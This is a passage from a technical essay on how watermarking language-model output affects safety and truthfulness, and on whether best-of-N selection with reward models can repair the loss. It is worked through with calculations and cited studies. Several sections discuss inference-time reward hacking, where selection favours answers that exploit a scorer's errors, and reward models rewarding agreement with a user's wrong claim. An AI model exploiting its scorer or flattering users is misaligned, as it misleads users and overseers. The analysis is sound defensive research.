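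Restoring the original rate of unsafe answers can take fewer candidates than restoring the mean reward. Suppose an answer is unsafe if its reward is more than 2σ below the unwatermarked mean for that prompt. Without a watermark, 2.3% of answers are unsafe. If the watermark lowers the mean by one σ, this rises to 15.9%. The better of two candidates is unsafe only if both are, which happens 2.5% of the time. Two candidates therefore almost restore the original rate, although the mean reward is still 0.44σ too low. This may partly explain why Verma and colleagues needed so few candidates to restore safety.

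### Spread among answers to the same prompt

The σ in the table has to be the spread of rewards among answers to one prompt. Rewards also differ between prompts. For example, a reward model may score every answer to an easy question higher than every answer to a hard one. Those differences don't add to the gain from best-of-N, since all N candidates answer the same prompt. Raising every candidate's reward by the same amount changes neither which candidate is chosen nor the gain from choosing it.

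When someone pools the rewards from many prompts, the two kinds of variation add up as variances:

(total spread)² = (spread between prompts)² + (spread within a prompt)²

Suppose that the total spread is 1 and the spread within a prompt is 0.4, which makes the spread between prompts 0.92. Four candidates then gain 1.03 × 0.4, or 0.41, rather than the 1.03 calculated from the total spread. A provider that used the total spread would conclude that two candidates are enough to close a gap of 0.5, but it needs six.

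The spread in scores between prompts may not measure anything real, because many reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged, so training does not determine the constant. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) therefore requires a reward model only to rank the answers to a fixed prompt, and defines a separate distribution of rewards for each prompt.

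The spread within a prompt also differs between prompts, and the average gain depends on the mean spread. If half the prompts have a spread of 0.57 and the other half always get equally good answers, the average variance within a prompt is the same as if every prompt had a spread of 0.4. But the average gain from four candidates is only 0.29 instead of 0.41, and all of it comes from the first half. The overall mean could recover even if the watermark did its damage on the second half.

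### How well does the formula fit the measurements?

Verma and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with measured rewards for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3-Mini. They found that the two agreed closely at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 but diverged at lower ones. They suggest that σ is easier to estimate reliably at high temperatures, when the model spreads its probability over more tokens, but they do not explain how they estimated σ.

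The close fit is surprising because the formula is a lower limit. With Gaussian rewards and the correct σ, the measured gain should exceed it by 29% for four candidates and 46% for eight. A close match at N = 4 means either that the estimated σ was too high or that very good answers were rarer than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

Pooling rewards from different prompts would make σ too high. If the spread within a prompt were 78% of the total, the overestimate would cancel the formula's shortfall at N = 4 almost exactly. Pooling would also explain the poor fit at low temperatures. As the temperature falls, the model's answers to each prompt become nearly identical, so the spread within the prompt shrinks towards zero, but easy and hard prompts still get different scores. With a spread of 0.92 between prompts and only 0.1 within them, the pooled formula predicts a gain of 0.74 from four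 candidates, but the true gain is 0.10. Publishing the spread within prompts at each temperature would show whether this happened.

A provider can avoid the problem by measuring the gain directly. The average gain from choosing the better of two answers is half the average difference between their scores, whatever the distribution, so two scored answers to each of 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate it. For larger N, the provider can score more answers per prompt and average the best score over every possible group of N. If four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, their mean is 0.40. The higher scores in the six possible pairs average 0.62, so the estimated gain from two candidates is 0.22 for that prompt.

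### Giving both models the same number of candidates

Both the theorem and the experiments compare the best of N watermarked answers with a single unwatermarked one. In Verma and colleagues' charts, the unwatermarked reward is a flat line, and the watermarked reward rises towards it as N grows.

Under the theorem's own assumptions, selection would improve the unwatermarked model by the same M_N · σ, so the difference between the two models is

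(M_N · σ) − (M_N · σ − ε) = ε

at every N. The table shows this for a watermark gap of 0.2 and a spread within prompts of 0.4, with rewards measured from the mean of a single unwatermarked answer:

| Candidates | Watermarked | Unwatermarked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Selecting from two candidates brings the watermarked model level with a single unwatermarked answer. This compensates for the harm without removing it, since the watermark still causes a loss of 0.2.

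The result depends on the two models having equal spreads. Verma and colleagues saw no significant difference in variance, but a watermark that flattens a model's choices could make its answers more varied, which would help selection. This would hardly matter in practice. If the spread were 0.44 with the watermark and 0.40 without it, the watermarked model would match the unwatermarked one only when M_N reached 5. That would take more than a million draws, since DasGupta and colleagues give an M_N of 4.86 for a million.

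The right baseline depends on the decision. For a provider that returns single answers today and now has to add a watermark, it is the single unwatermarked answer, because the provider wants to know whether users will be worse off than before. A provider that already chooses among several candidates would lose about ε by adding a watermark. A provider that adds selection and a watermark together would also lose about ε compared with adding selection alone.

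Running best-of-N on the unwatermarked models as well would show how much of the measured recovery comes from selection in general. The method would be the same, with N unwatermarked answers to each prompt instead of one.

### If rewards are not Gaussian

For ordinary prompts, the Gaussian model seems a reasonable approximation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 chat prompts on code, mathematics and other topics. They trained reward models on comparisons between these answers, and treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the true quality. A formula based on choosing among independent Gaussian rewards explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

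Harmful requests are different, because most answers either refuse or comply. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) consider the simplest such case. A model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one. Best-of-N returns the bad answer with probability 1/2ᴺ. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 2/2ᴺ standard deviations and never exceeds one.

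A general formula covers every distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives it from the percentile of each answer among all possible answers to the prompt. The best of N falls at or below percentile u only if all N answers do, which has probability uᴺ. If Q(u) is the reward at percentile u, the mean reward of the best answer is

∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this integral shows that no distribution with standard deviation σ can gain more than σ(N − 1)/√(2N − 1).

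| Candidates | Gaussian rewards | Two equally likely answers | Limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 2.69 |

The upper limit is useful for ruling out a repair. If the gap exceeds 0.58 standard deviations on every prompt, two candidates can't close it, however the rewards are distributed. There is no useful lower limit. If 5% of a model's answers are bad and the rest are equally good, even a thousand candidates gain only 0.23 standard deviations, because avoiding every bad answer gains no more than that.

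The Gaussian table can give the wrong N for such requests. In the invented case, the original model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and the watermarked one 28%. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the gap in average reward is 0.23 and the watermarked model's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.45. The ratio is 0.51, for which the table gives two candidates. But even with a perfect scorer, two candidates leave the compliance rate at 7.8%, as calculated earlier, so the provider needs a third. In general, if the original model complies with probability p and the watermarked one with probability q, the provider needs at least ln p/ln q candidates to match the original.

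When there are only two kinds of answer and both models use the same N, the difference between the models also no longer stays at ε. Best-of-4 lowers compliance to 0.6% for the watermarked model and 0.0006% for the original. This shrinks the difference from 23 percentage points to 0.6, but raises the ratio of the watermarked model's compliance rate to the original's from about six to nearly a thousand. That ratio may still matter to a provider that receives many harmful requests.

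### Ranks instead of rewards

Mean reward depends on the reward model's scale. Stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom would leave the ranking of the candidates unchanged, so best-of-N would return the same answers. But it would change the ratio ε/σ and the N at which mean reward appears to recover. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for judging methods instead by win rate, which is how often one model's answer beats another's.

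Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of N answers beats a single answer from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Without ties, it wins exactly that often, because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. So the better of two wins two-thirds of the time and the best of four wins 80%, whatever the distribution of scores.

A watermark lowers these rates when the watermarked answer is compared with an unwatermarked one. With Gaussian rewards, a gap of 0.2 and a spread of 0.4, a single watermarked answer beats a single unwatermarked one 36% of the time. The better of two watermarked answers wins 52% of the time, compared with 67% without the gap.

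Beirami and colleagues also prove a limit on how far selection shifts a model's answers from their single-draw distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. This limit is 0.19 nats for two candidates and 0.64 for four. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are Gaussian, a shift of K nats can raise the expected reward by at most σ · √(2K), whatever selection rule the provider uses. For 0.64 nats that maximum is 1.13σ, and best-of-4 achieves 1.03σ. A better rule could therefore gain little more without shifting the answers' distribution further.

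All these calculations assume that a higher score means a better answer. If the scorer makes errors, more candidates can make the result worse, because the provider is more likely to draw an answer that the scorer overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* constructs a case in which the returned answer's true quality falls short of a better model's by at least 0.17 · √N · e, where e is the scorer's typical error. Going from 4 to 16 candidates doubles that minimum shortfall, whereas the Gaussian gain rises by 72%. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is the best possible method for win rate if the provider tunes N, but they also find that when N is too large, the method favors answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

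## When does selection fail to restore safety or truthfulness?

Selection fails when no candidate is acceptable or when the scorer ranks a bad candidate above a good one. Verma and colleagues observed three such failures with watermarked models. The standard Gumbel watermark produced identical candidates. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity did not restore safety or truthfulness. With the Skywork reward model as the scorer, Phi-3-Mini refused slightly more harmless requests than it had without a watermark. The evidence for other kinds of failure comes from calculations and from tests on unwatermarked text.

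### No safe candidate

Let u be the probability that a single watermarked answer to a given prompt is unsafe. If the scorer always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones, best-of-N returns an unsafe answer only when all N candidates are unsafe, which happens with probability uᴺ.

The average rate of unsafe answers doesn't reveal how u varies between prompts. The table shows four invented models that each give unsafe answers 30% of the time:

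| Unsafe probability by prompt | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.3 for every prompt | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| u = 0.6 for half the prompts, 0 for the rest | 30% | 18% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| u = 0.9 for a third of the prompts, 0 for the rest | 30% | 27% | 22% | 14% |
| u = 1 for 30% of the prompts, 0 for the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A provider can find out which row it resembles by drawing four answers to each test prompt and measuring the share of prompts for which all four are unsafe. No scorer choosing among those four answers can bring the unsafe rate below that share. Verma and colleagues report unsafe answers by category, not by prompt, so it is unclear how close their two reward models came to this limit. But they measured large reductions, so many prompts with an unsafe watermarked answer must also have had a safe one among the candidates.

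Some prompts, especially attack prompts written to get past safety training, probably have a u close to 1 even without a watermark. Selection can't help with these prompts, but the watermark didn't cause the problem. The prompts that matter for repair are those where the watermark has made safe answers rare.

The green list can do only limited damage at any one choice. In the invented case, with δ = 2, it lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 72% at worst. The modified Gumbel watermark has no such limit. For about 1 key in 170, it raises the probability of "comply" from 5% to more than 90%. With any of those keys, all four candidates comply at least 66% of the time.

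When good answers are rare, the scorer's mistakes also matter more. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* measures this rarity with a coverage number C, which is 100 if the ideal model always gives a kind of answer that the real model gives 1% of the time. For any selection method and any C of at least 16, there is a case in which the returned answer falls short of the ideal by at least ¼ · √C · s, where s is the typical error in the scores. When C is 100, that shortfall is at least 2.5 times the typical error.

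### Wrong rankings

Now suppose that the scorer makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that it gives the higher score to the unsafe answer when one candidate is safe and the other is not. With two candidates, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is

u² + 2u(1 − u)e

The first term covers two unsafe candidates, and the second covers one safe and one unsafe. If u = 0.2, a perfect scorer lowers the unsafe rate from 20% to 4%, but a scorer with e = 0.25 lowers it only to 12%. At e = 0.5 the rate stays at 20%, because the scorer is choosing at random. Above 0.5, selection raises the unsafe rate. If the scorer always favours the unsafe answer, the rate reaches 36% with two candidates and 59% with four.

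In several of Verma and colleagues' tests, perplexity behaved like a scorer with e near 0.5 or above. This is the clearest evidence from watermarked text that drawing more candidates does not help without a suitable scorer.

Good reward models have a much lower e on standard safety tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer out of four, where random choice would be right 25% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Verma and colleagues used as their second scorer was right on 96.7% of the safety items and 84.6% of the factuality items.

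These results put bounds on e, the scorer's average error rate on a single pair. Whenever the scorer picks a wrong answer, it has ranked one, two or all three wrong answers above the right one, so e is between 1.1% and 3.3% for safety and between 5% and 15% for factuality. With u = 0.2, best-of-2 would return an unsafe answer 4.4% to 5.1% of the time and a false one 5.6% to 8.9% of the time.

However, the safety score is a poor measure of overrefusal. Malik and colleagues built each safety item from one refusal and three answers that comply, so a scorer that always ranked refusals first would get every item right. So a high score is consistent with Verma and colleagues' finding that the Skywork model left Phi-3-Mini slightly too cautious.

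Accuracy also depends on the test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 82.8% accuracy for the same model on the harmlessness part of RMB, another best-of-N benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 68.2%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on inputs with realistic changes and found that nearly all were fragile on safety. Watermarking also changes the input, since it adds word choices that the language model would rarely make, but nobody appears to have measured whether it raises e.

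Reward models for ordinary chat may not be suitable for agents, which take actions as well as write answers. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) tests how well models judge the steps of agents that work with images and text. GPT-4o was right 61.4% of the time overall but only 39.2% on safety. Newer models may do better, but a provider would need to test these on agents' actions before relying on them.

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question, on topics including maths, code and general knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

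### Candidates that share a green list

The calculation of uᴺ treats the candidates as independent given the prompt and the key. But if they all use the same key, an unlucky key affects all of them.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and every candidate begins "The capital of Australia is". The preceding tokens are the same, so the candidates share one green list for the next token. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are single tokens with equal probability and only "Sydney" is green, a watermark with δ = 2 lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 50% to 12%. All four candidates then name Sydney 60% of the time, compared with 6% without a watermark, and even a perfect scorer can't select a correct answer when no candidate contains one.

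A low temperature makes this worse if the software adds the bonus before dividing by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" is only 1.8%, and all four candidates are wrong 93% of the time.

Other keys favour "Canberra" or treat both cities alike. Averaged over keys, a single answer is wrong half the time under every watermark in the table, but the chance that all four are wrong varies widely:

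| Watermark and keys | All four candidates name Sydney |
|---|---|
| No watermark, or a different key for each candidate | 6% |
| Green list (γ = 0.25, δ = 2), one key | 15% |
| Modified Gumbel, one key | 20% |
| Standard Gumbel, one key | 50% |

The figure for the modified Gumbel watermark comes from averaging over random keys. When two tokens are equally likely, a random key makes the probability of "Sydney" uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of its fourth power is one-fifth.

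In longer answers, the candidates may reach the same fact through different words. Whether they still share a green list depends on h, the number of preceding tokens that the software hashes. With h = 1, the green list after "is" is the same in every sentence. With a larger h, the candidates share a list only if their last h tokens match, which is still likely when all of them restate the question.

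The standard Gumbel watermark is the extreme case because it makes all the candidates identical. We can infer that a shared green list also weakens best-of-N, but no published experiment appears to have compared four candidates under one key with four under different keys. The comparison could simply count how often all four candidates for a prompt are wrong. If sharing a key matters, this should happen less often when each candidate has its own key, even though single answers are just as accurate. Using separate keys would also be the remedy, although the detector would then have more keys to try.

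### Facts the scorer doesn't know

Selection cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. If a model never names Canberra as the capital of Australia, generating more candidates will not help. A watermark leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes the model express it less reliably, so a correct answer will often be among the candidates. The reward model must then score that answer highest without a reference answer or any way to look up facts.

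When a reward model can't identify the correct answer, its score has to depend on other features of the text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that Verma and colleagues used, and found that several such features affected the scores.

One cause of failure is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. Adding this to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the confident one higher, although the hesitant one is less misleading. Selection may therefore return a wrong answer if the only correct watermarked candidate is hesitant and the other three are confident.

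Agreement with the user also raises an answer's score. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The Skywork model then favoured the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and another 8-billion-parameter model did so 58% of the time. With e = 0.31 and u = 0.2, best-of-2 would leave 14% of answers false, compared with 4% for a perfect scorer. Questions based on a common misconception could be especially vulnerable, because the user may state the misconception as a fact.

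Length can bias the score in either direction. Fein and colleagues had reward models score correct and wrong solutions to school maths problems. An older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it often picked the correct solution after the researchers had made that solution nearly three times as long. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

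ArmoRM's correction for wordiness may not solve this problem, because its developers fitted it to a whole dataset. Fein and colleagues point out that such corrections are not guaranteed to work when comparing candidates for the same prompt, as best-of-N does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift optimization pressure to another. It describes how earlier attempts to remove length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

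People do not share all of these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as length and list formatting had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

Watermarks may also cause the kind of errors that are hardest for reward models to detect. Malik and colleagues collected false answers both from models that erred unprompted and from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. Errors caused by a watermark are probably more like the unprompted ones, because the model still chooses among plausible words. Slightly more than half of the false answers in the benchmark came from models instructed to make errors, so the Skywork model's 84.6% may overstate its accuracy on watermarked text.

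ArmoRM, the main scorer in Verma and colleagues' experiments, does much worse than the Skywork model on tests of correctness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares the two on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to questions on maths, science, code and other topics. The Skywork model was right 83.4% of the time and ArmoRM 60.6%. With u = 0.2, selection would lower the rate of false answers from 20% to 9.3% with the Skywork model and 16.6% with ArmoRM, so ArmoRM would remove less than a fifth of the errors.

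Yet ArmoRM restored truthfulness with two to four candidates in Verma and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA. Its training data very probably included the TruthfulQA questions, and its weak results elsewhere make that overlap more worrying. The questions may also be easier for it than university-level science.

### Too many candidates

A scorer that is right about most pairs can still fail when it has many candidates to choose from. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are safe and 19% are unsafe in an obvious way, so that the scorer ranks them last. The remaining 1% are unsafe in a way that the scorer mistakes for excellence, so it ranks them first. Best-of-N returns an unsafe answer if at least one candidate belongs to the overrated 1%, or if all the candidates are obviously unsafe:

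1 − 0.99ᴺ + 0.19ᴺ

| Candidates | Unsafe answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 32 | 27.5% |

This scorer ranks 95% of mixed pairs correctly, but it works best with three candidates. With 23 or more, the result is worse than with no selection. The obviously unsafe answers have almost disappeared by four candidates, while each extra candidate adds another chance to draw an answer that the scorer overrates.

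In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the item most. They state a theorem that, as N grows, the true quality of the returned answer either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once.

The theorem needs an extra condition, because it fails if true quality rises and falls several times as the score increases. Suppose that answers below the 50th percentile of scores are bad, those between the 50th and 99th are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad, and those above the 99.99th are good. The returned answer is then good 49% of the time with one candidate, 92% with five, 10% with a thousand and 99% with fifty thousand. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as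 the score increases, as in the table above.

Several experiments on unwatermarked text found that answers eventually got worse as the number of candidates, N, increased. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Performance declined when N exceeded 16.

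Better scorers can delay the decline. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that performance on five demanding correctness tests kept improving with more candidates for all the Skywork models, except one small model on a set of difficult science questions.

Nobody has shown this kind of decline with watermarked text. Verma and colleagues' reward charts could not reveal it, because ArmoRM both chose and scored the answers. Their safety and truthfulness tests used only two and four candidates, and the good results suggest that overrated answers were not common enough at those numbers to cancel the benefit. A provider should be more cautious about drawing dozens of candidates, which it might do if it relied on the loose Gaussian guarantee in their theorem.

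Researchers have proposed several remedies for scorers that overrate some answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces a form of rejection sampling that limits how strongly selection can favour high scores, and proves that extra candidates eventually stop making the result worse. Sriraman and Block describe a simpler variant of best-of-N that provably removes the problem when win rate is the measure of quality. Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

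Soft selection can make unsafe answers more likely when there are few candidates. If the overrated answers in the example above score 2, the safe ones 1 and the obviously unsafe ones 0, and λ = 2, then soft selection from 32 candidates returns an unsafe answer about 10% of the time, compared with 27.5% for ordinary best-of-N. With four candidates, it raises the rate from 4% to about 7%, because it sometimes returns an obviously unsafe answer that best-of-N would have rejected. For the two to four candidates that Verma and colleagues recommend, keeping N small may protect better than soft selection.

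Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds the best N or λ from examples whose true quality is known. A provider could similarly have people judge the selected answers at N = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and stop increasing N when quality stops improving. Safety and truthfulness would have to be judged separately, since they may peak at different values of N.

### Separate scorers for safety and truth

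When a single reward combines several qualities, a high rating for one can offset a low rating for another. Suppose a harmful request looks like a technical question, and the reward model gives safety and helpfulness equal weight. A refusal rated 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness scores 0.60. An unsafe answer rated 0.3 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness scores 0.65, so the software returns it despite its low safety rating.

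With separate scorers, the software can first discard every candidate with a low safety rating and then pick the most truthful or helpful of the rest. It should not also rank the rest by safety, because a refusal is usually the safest answer even to a harmless question, and the provider would end up exchanging unsafe answers for overrefusals.

Malik and colleagues' results suggest that specialised scorers have a modest advantage. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different collections of preferences:

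| Training data | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu preferences | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Skywork preferences | 62.5% | 92.0% |
| Both | 74.3% | 89.6% |

Using the first model for factuality and the second for safety would gain 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively, over the model trained on both collections. A general reputation for quality can also mislead, since the best of the three models for safety was by far the worst for factuality.

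Two scorers provide less protection if they make the same mistakes. A provider can check this by measuring how often both overrate the same bad answer. If each scorer overrates 5% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both will overrate the same one only 0.25% of the time. If their errors overlap, the rate could be as high as 5%, at which point the second scorer would add no protection.

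### A minimum score and a safe fallback

When every candidate is unsafe, selecting among them cannot produce a safe response. A provider can instead set a minimum safety score and return a fixed refusal whenever no candidate reaches it. This handles prompts for which u = 1, where generating more candidates does not help.

The minimum score has to mean the same thing for every prompt. Reward models that learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't meet this requirement. A classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe is more suitable, as is a rating learned on a fixed scale, like those in ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model).

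Drawing more candidates makes the fallback less reliable on the most dangerous prompts. Suppose that all of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe and the safety check misses 5% of unsafe answers. With one candidate, an unsafe answer passes 5% of the time. With four, at least one passes 18.5% of the time, and the software returns it. If the software instead refused whenever at least three of the four candidates failed the check, the rate would fall to 1.4%. Both calculations assume that the check's mistakes are independent. If it misses a whole type of harm, all four candidates may pass.

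A fallback increases overrefusals. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and 300 of the harmful ones always draw unsafe answers. With four candidates and the simple rule, the fallback stops about 244 of the 300. If it wrongly replaces the answers to one harmless request in a thousand, it refuses 999 harmless requests, or about four for each unsafe answer it prevents. A stricter minimum would stop more unsafe answers but refuse more harmless requests, many of them probably questions like the one about killing a Python process.

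For factual questions, the equivalent fallback is to admit uncertainty when no candidate seems reliable. The provider would have to make this a fixed rule rather than add "I don't know" to the candidates, because Fein and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model would often rank that answer below a confident wrong one.

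## Can resampling embed the watermark with less harm?

A provider can embed a watermark without changing the model's probabilities by drawing several texts and using the key to choose which one to return. In tests, texts chosen this way were often about as fluent as unwatermarked ones. But the selection can still favour one kind of answer over another, so these methods can also change how often a model refuses.

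### Choosing drafts by detector score

*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) uses the watermark detector to choose among candidate texts. The key gives each token a random score that depends on the token and a few tokens before it. In text written without the key, these scores behave like draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector adds up the scores and computes the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. In the simplest version, the provider draws n texts from the unmodified model and returns the one for which this probability is lowest.

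That version is far too weak. If each text passes the detector by chance with probability f, the false positive rate, then at least one of n texts passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is one in a million, reaching a detection rate of 96% takes about 3.2 million texts.

The method becomes practical when the provider chooses chunk by chunk. The model writes n drafts of the first chunk, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The model then writes n continuations of that draft, and so on. When a 512-token answer is split into 9 chunks with 15 drafts of each, a detector that knows where the chunks begin catches 96% of texts at the same false positive rate. Together, the drafts contain about as many tokens as 15 whole answers.

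Choosing drafts chunk by chunk works better because the small advantages add up. The best of n drafts of a chunk scores on average M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is the expected maximum that also determined the gain from choosing by reward. Choosing the best draft for each of N equal-length chunks raises the z-score of the whole text by √N · M_n. With 16 chunks and 10 drafts of each, the increase is 4 × 1.54, or about 6.2, which is above the 4.75 needed for a false positive rate of one in a million.

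Giboulot and Furon tested this setting on 296 news articles, book summaries and stories, each up to 256 tokens long, generated by Llama-3-8B. They detected the watermark in nearly all of them at every temperature. The green-list watermark with δ = 3 raised perplexity more but was much harder to detect. Giboulot and Furon judged quality only by perplexity and by word overlap with a reference text, because other measures did not vary consistently with the strength of the watermark. Neither measure shows whether an answer is safe, and choosing by perplexity failed to restore safety in Verma and colleagues' tests.

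### When several drafts are identical

Every draft comes from the original model, but the selected drafts don't follow its distribution exactly, even on average over keys. Identical drafts get the same score, so each distinct draft is equally likely to be selected when averaged over keys, however many copies of it there are.

With two drafts this makes no difference. If a chunk has probability p, both drafts match it with probability p², and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case it is chosen half the time. Its total probability of being chosen is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p. But two drafts give a weak signal. At a false positive rate of one in a million, detecting even half of the texts takes about 71 chunks per text.

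With more drafts, common chunks lose probability to rare ones. Giboulot and Furon consider this irrelevant in practice, because almost every chunk of many tokens has a tiny probability. That is reasonable for stories and news. A refusal, however, may be a stock sentence that the model repeats word for word. Suppose that the model in the invented case refuses with the same sentence 95% of the time and otherwise starts a compliant answer, never twice in the same words. With ten drafts, the refusal's average probability falls to

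(1 − 0.95¹¹) / (11 × 0.05) = 78%

so the model complies with 22% of harmful requests instead of 5%. That is a larger average rise than the green list causes, although the green list changes the model's probabilities and WaterMax does not.

Beam search could make this worse. Giboulot and Furon recommend using it for the first four to six tokens of each draft so that the drafts differ. It finds ten different, fairly probable openings, and each then has roughly a 10% chance of starting the returned chunk, whatever its original probability. If three of the ten led to compliant answers, the model would comply about 30% of the time. Giboulot and Furon saw almost no loss in perplexity with six tokens of beam search, but they tested creative writing, which can begin well in many ways.

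A provider can check for this with little compute by sampling the first few words of ten responses to each of a few hundred harmful prompts and counting how many are identical.

### Marking sentences by their meaning

Sentence-level methods use the same principle but mark the meaning of a sentence, so that the watermark survives paraphrasing. SemStamp, from 2023, is the model for most of them. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe how it works:

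1. An encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, places the previous sentence at a point in a space that random planes divide into regions.
2. The region of that sentence seeds a pseudorandom choice of which regions are valid for the next one.
3. The language model draws candidate sentences, and the software accepts the first that lands in a valid region and far enough from its border. If it reaches a maximum number of draws, it returns the last candidate anyway.

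A later variant, k-SemStamp, replaces the planes with clusters of similar sentences. The detector encodes each sentence of a text and counts how many are in valid regions.

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *PMARK* that if the valid regions hold a share α of the model's probability, this makes every valid sentence 1/α times as likely and every other sentence impossible, provided the software can keep drawing. Averaged over keys, the resulting distribution equals the original only if all regions are equally probable.

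Refusals fall far short of that condition. By default, SemStamp uses eight regions, of which two are valid. Suppose that a model complies 5% of the time, and that all its refusals fall in one region and all its compliant openings in another. For 21% of the possible choices of valid regions, only the compliant region is valid, and the software redraws until the model complies. For another 21%, only the refusal region is valid, and the model always refuses. In the remaining cases, both or neither are valid, and compliance stays at 5%. Average compliance therefore rises to about 24%.

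### Splitting the candidates at the median

PMark, which Huo and colleagues propose, guarantees equal halves by splitting the candidates at their median similarity. For each sentence, the model draws 64 candidates. The software computes how similar each one is to a fixed random direction in the encoder's space and finds the median. A key bit decides whether to keep the upper or the lower half, with ties broken at random. The software repeats this with three more directions, halving the remaining candidates each time, and returns one of the last four at random.

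This method is distortion-free. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every candidate has a one-half chance of surviving each halving. All 64 candidates therefore have the same 1 in 64 chance of being returned, and a random one of 64 ordinary draws has the original distribution. This holds even when some candidates are identical refusals, because the software treats each copy as a separate candidate. In the invented example, average compliance stays at exactly 5%.

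Huo and colleagues tested PMark on 500 samples from each of two datasets, using Mistral-7B and a smaller model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.8% of watermarked texts, and at least 95% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The detection rate for the ordinary green-list watermark fell to between 0.6% and 54% after the same paraphrasing.

The guarantee covers one text averaged over keys, so it has the same gap as the Gumbel watermark's. PMark assigns its key bits by position, so the first sentence of every answer gets the same four bits. Suppose compliant openings lie on the same side of refusals in each of the four directions. One key in 16 then keeps that side in all four and raises compliance from 5% to about 71%. Under the other 15 keys, compliance averages 0.6%. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries remain an open problem.

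Detection is also awkward because the detector needs the prompt and the model to draw new candidates and re-estimate the medians. An offline version assumes that every median is zero and returns the candidate that best matches the key bits. Its watermark is nearly as detectable, but it loses the distortion-free guarantee.

### Staying close to the previous sentence

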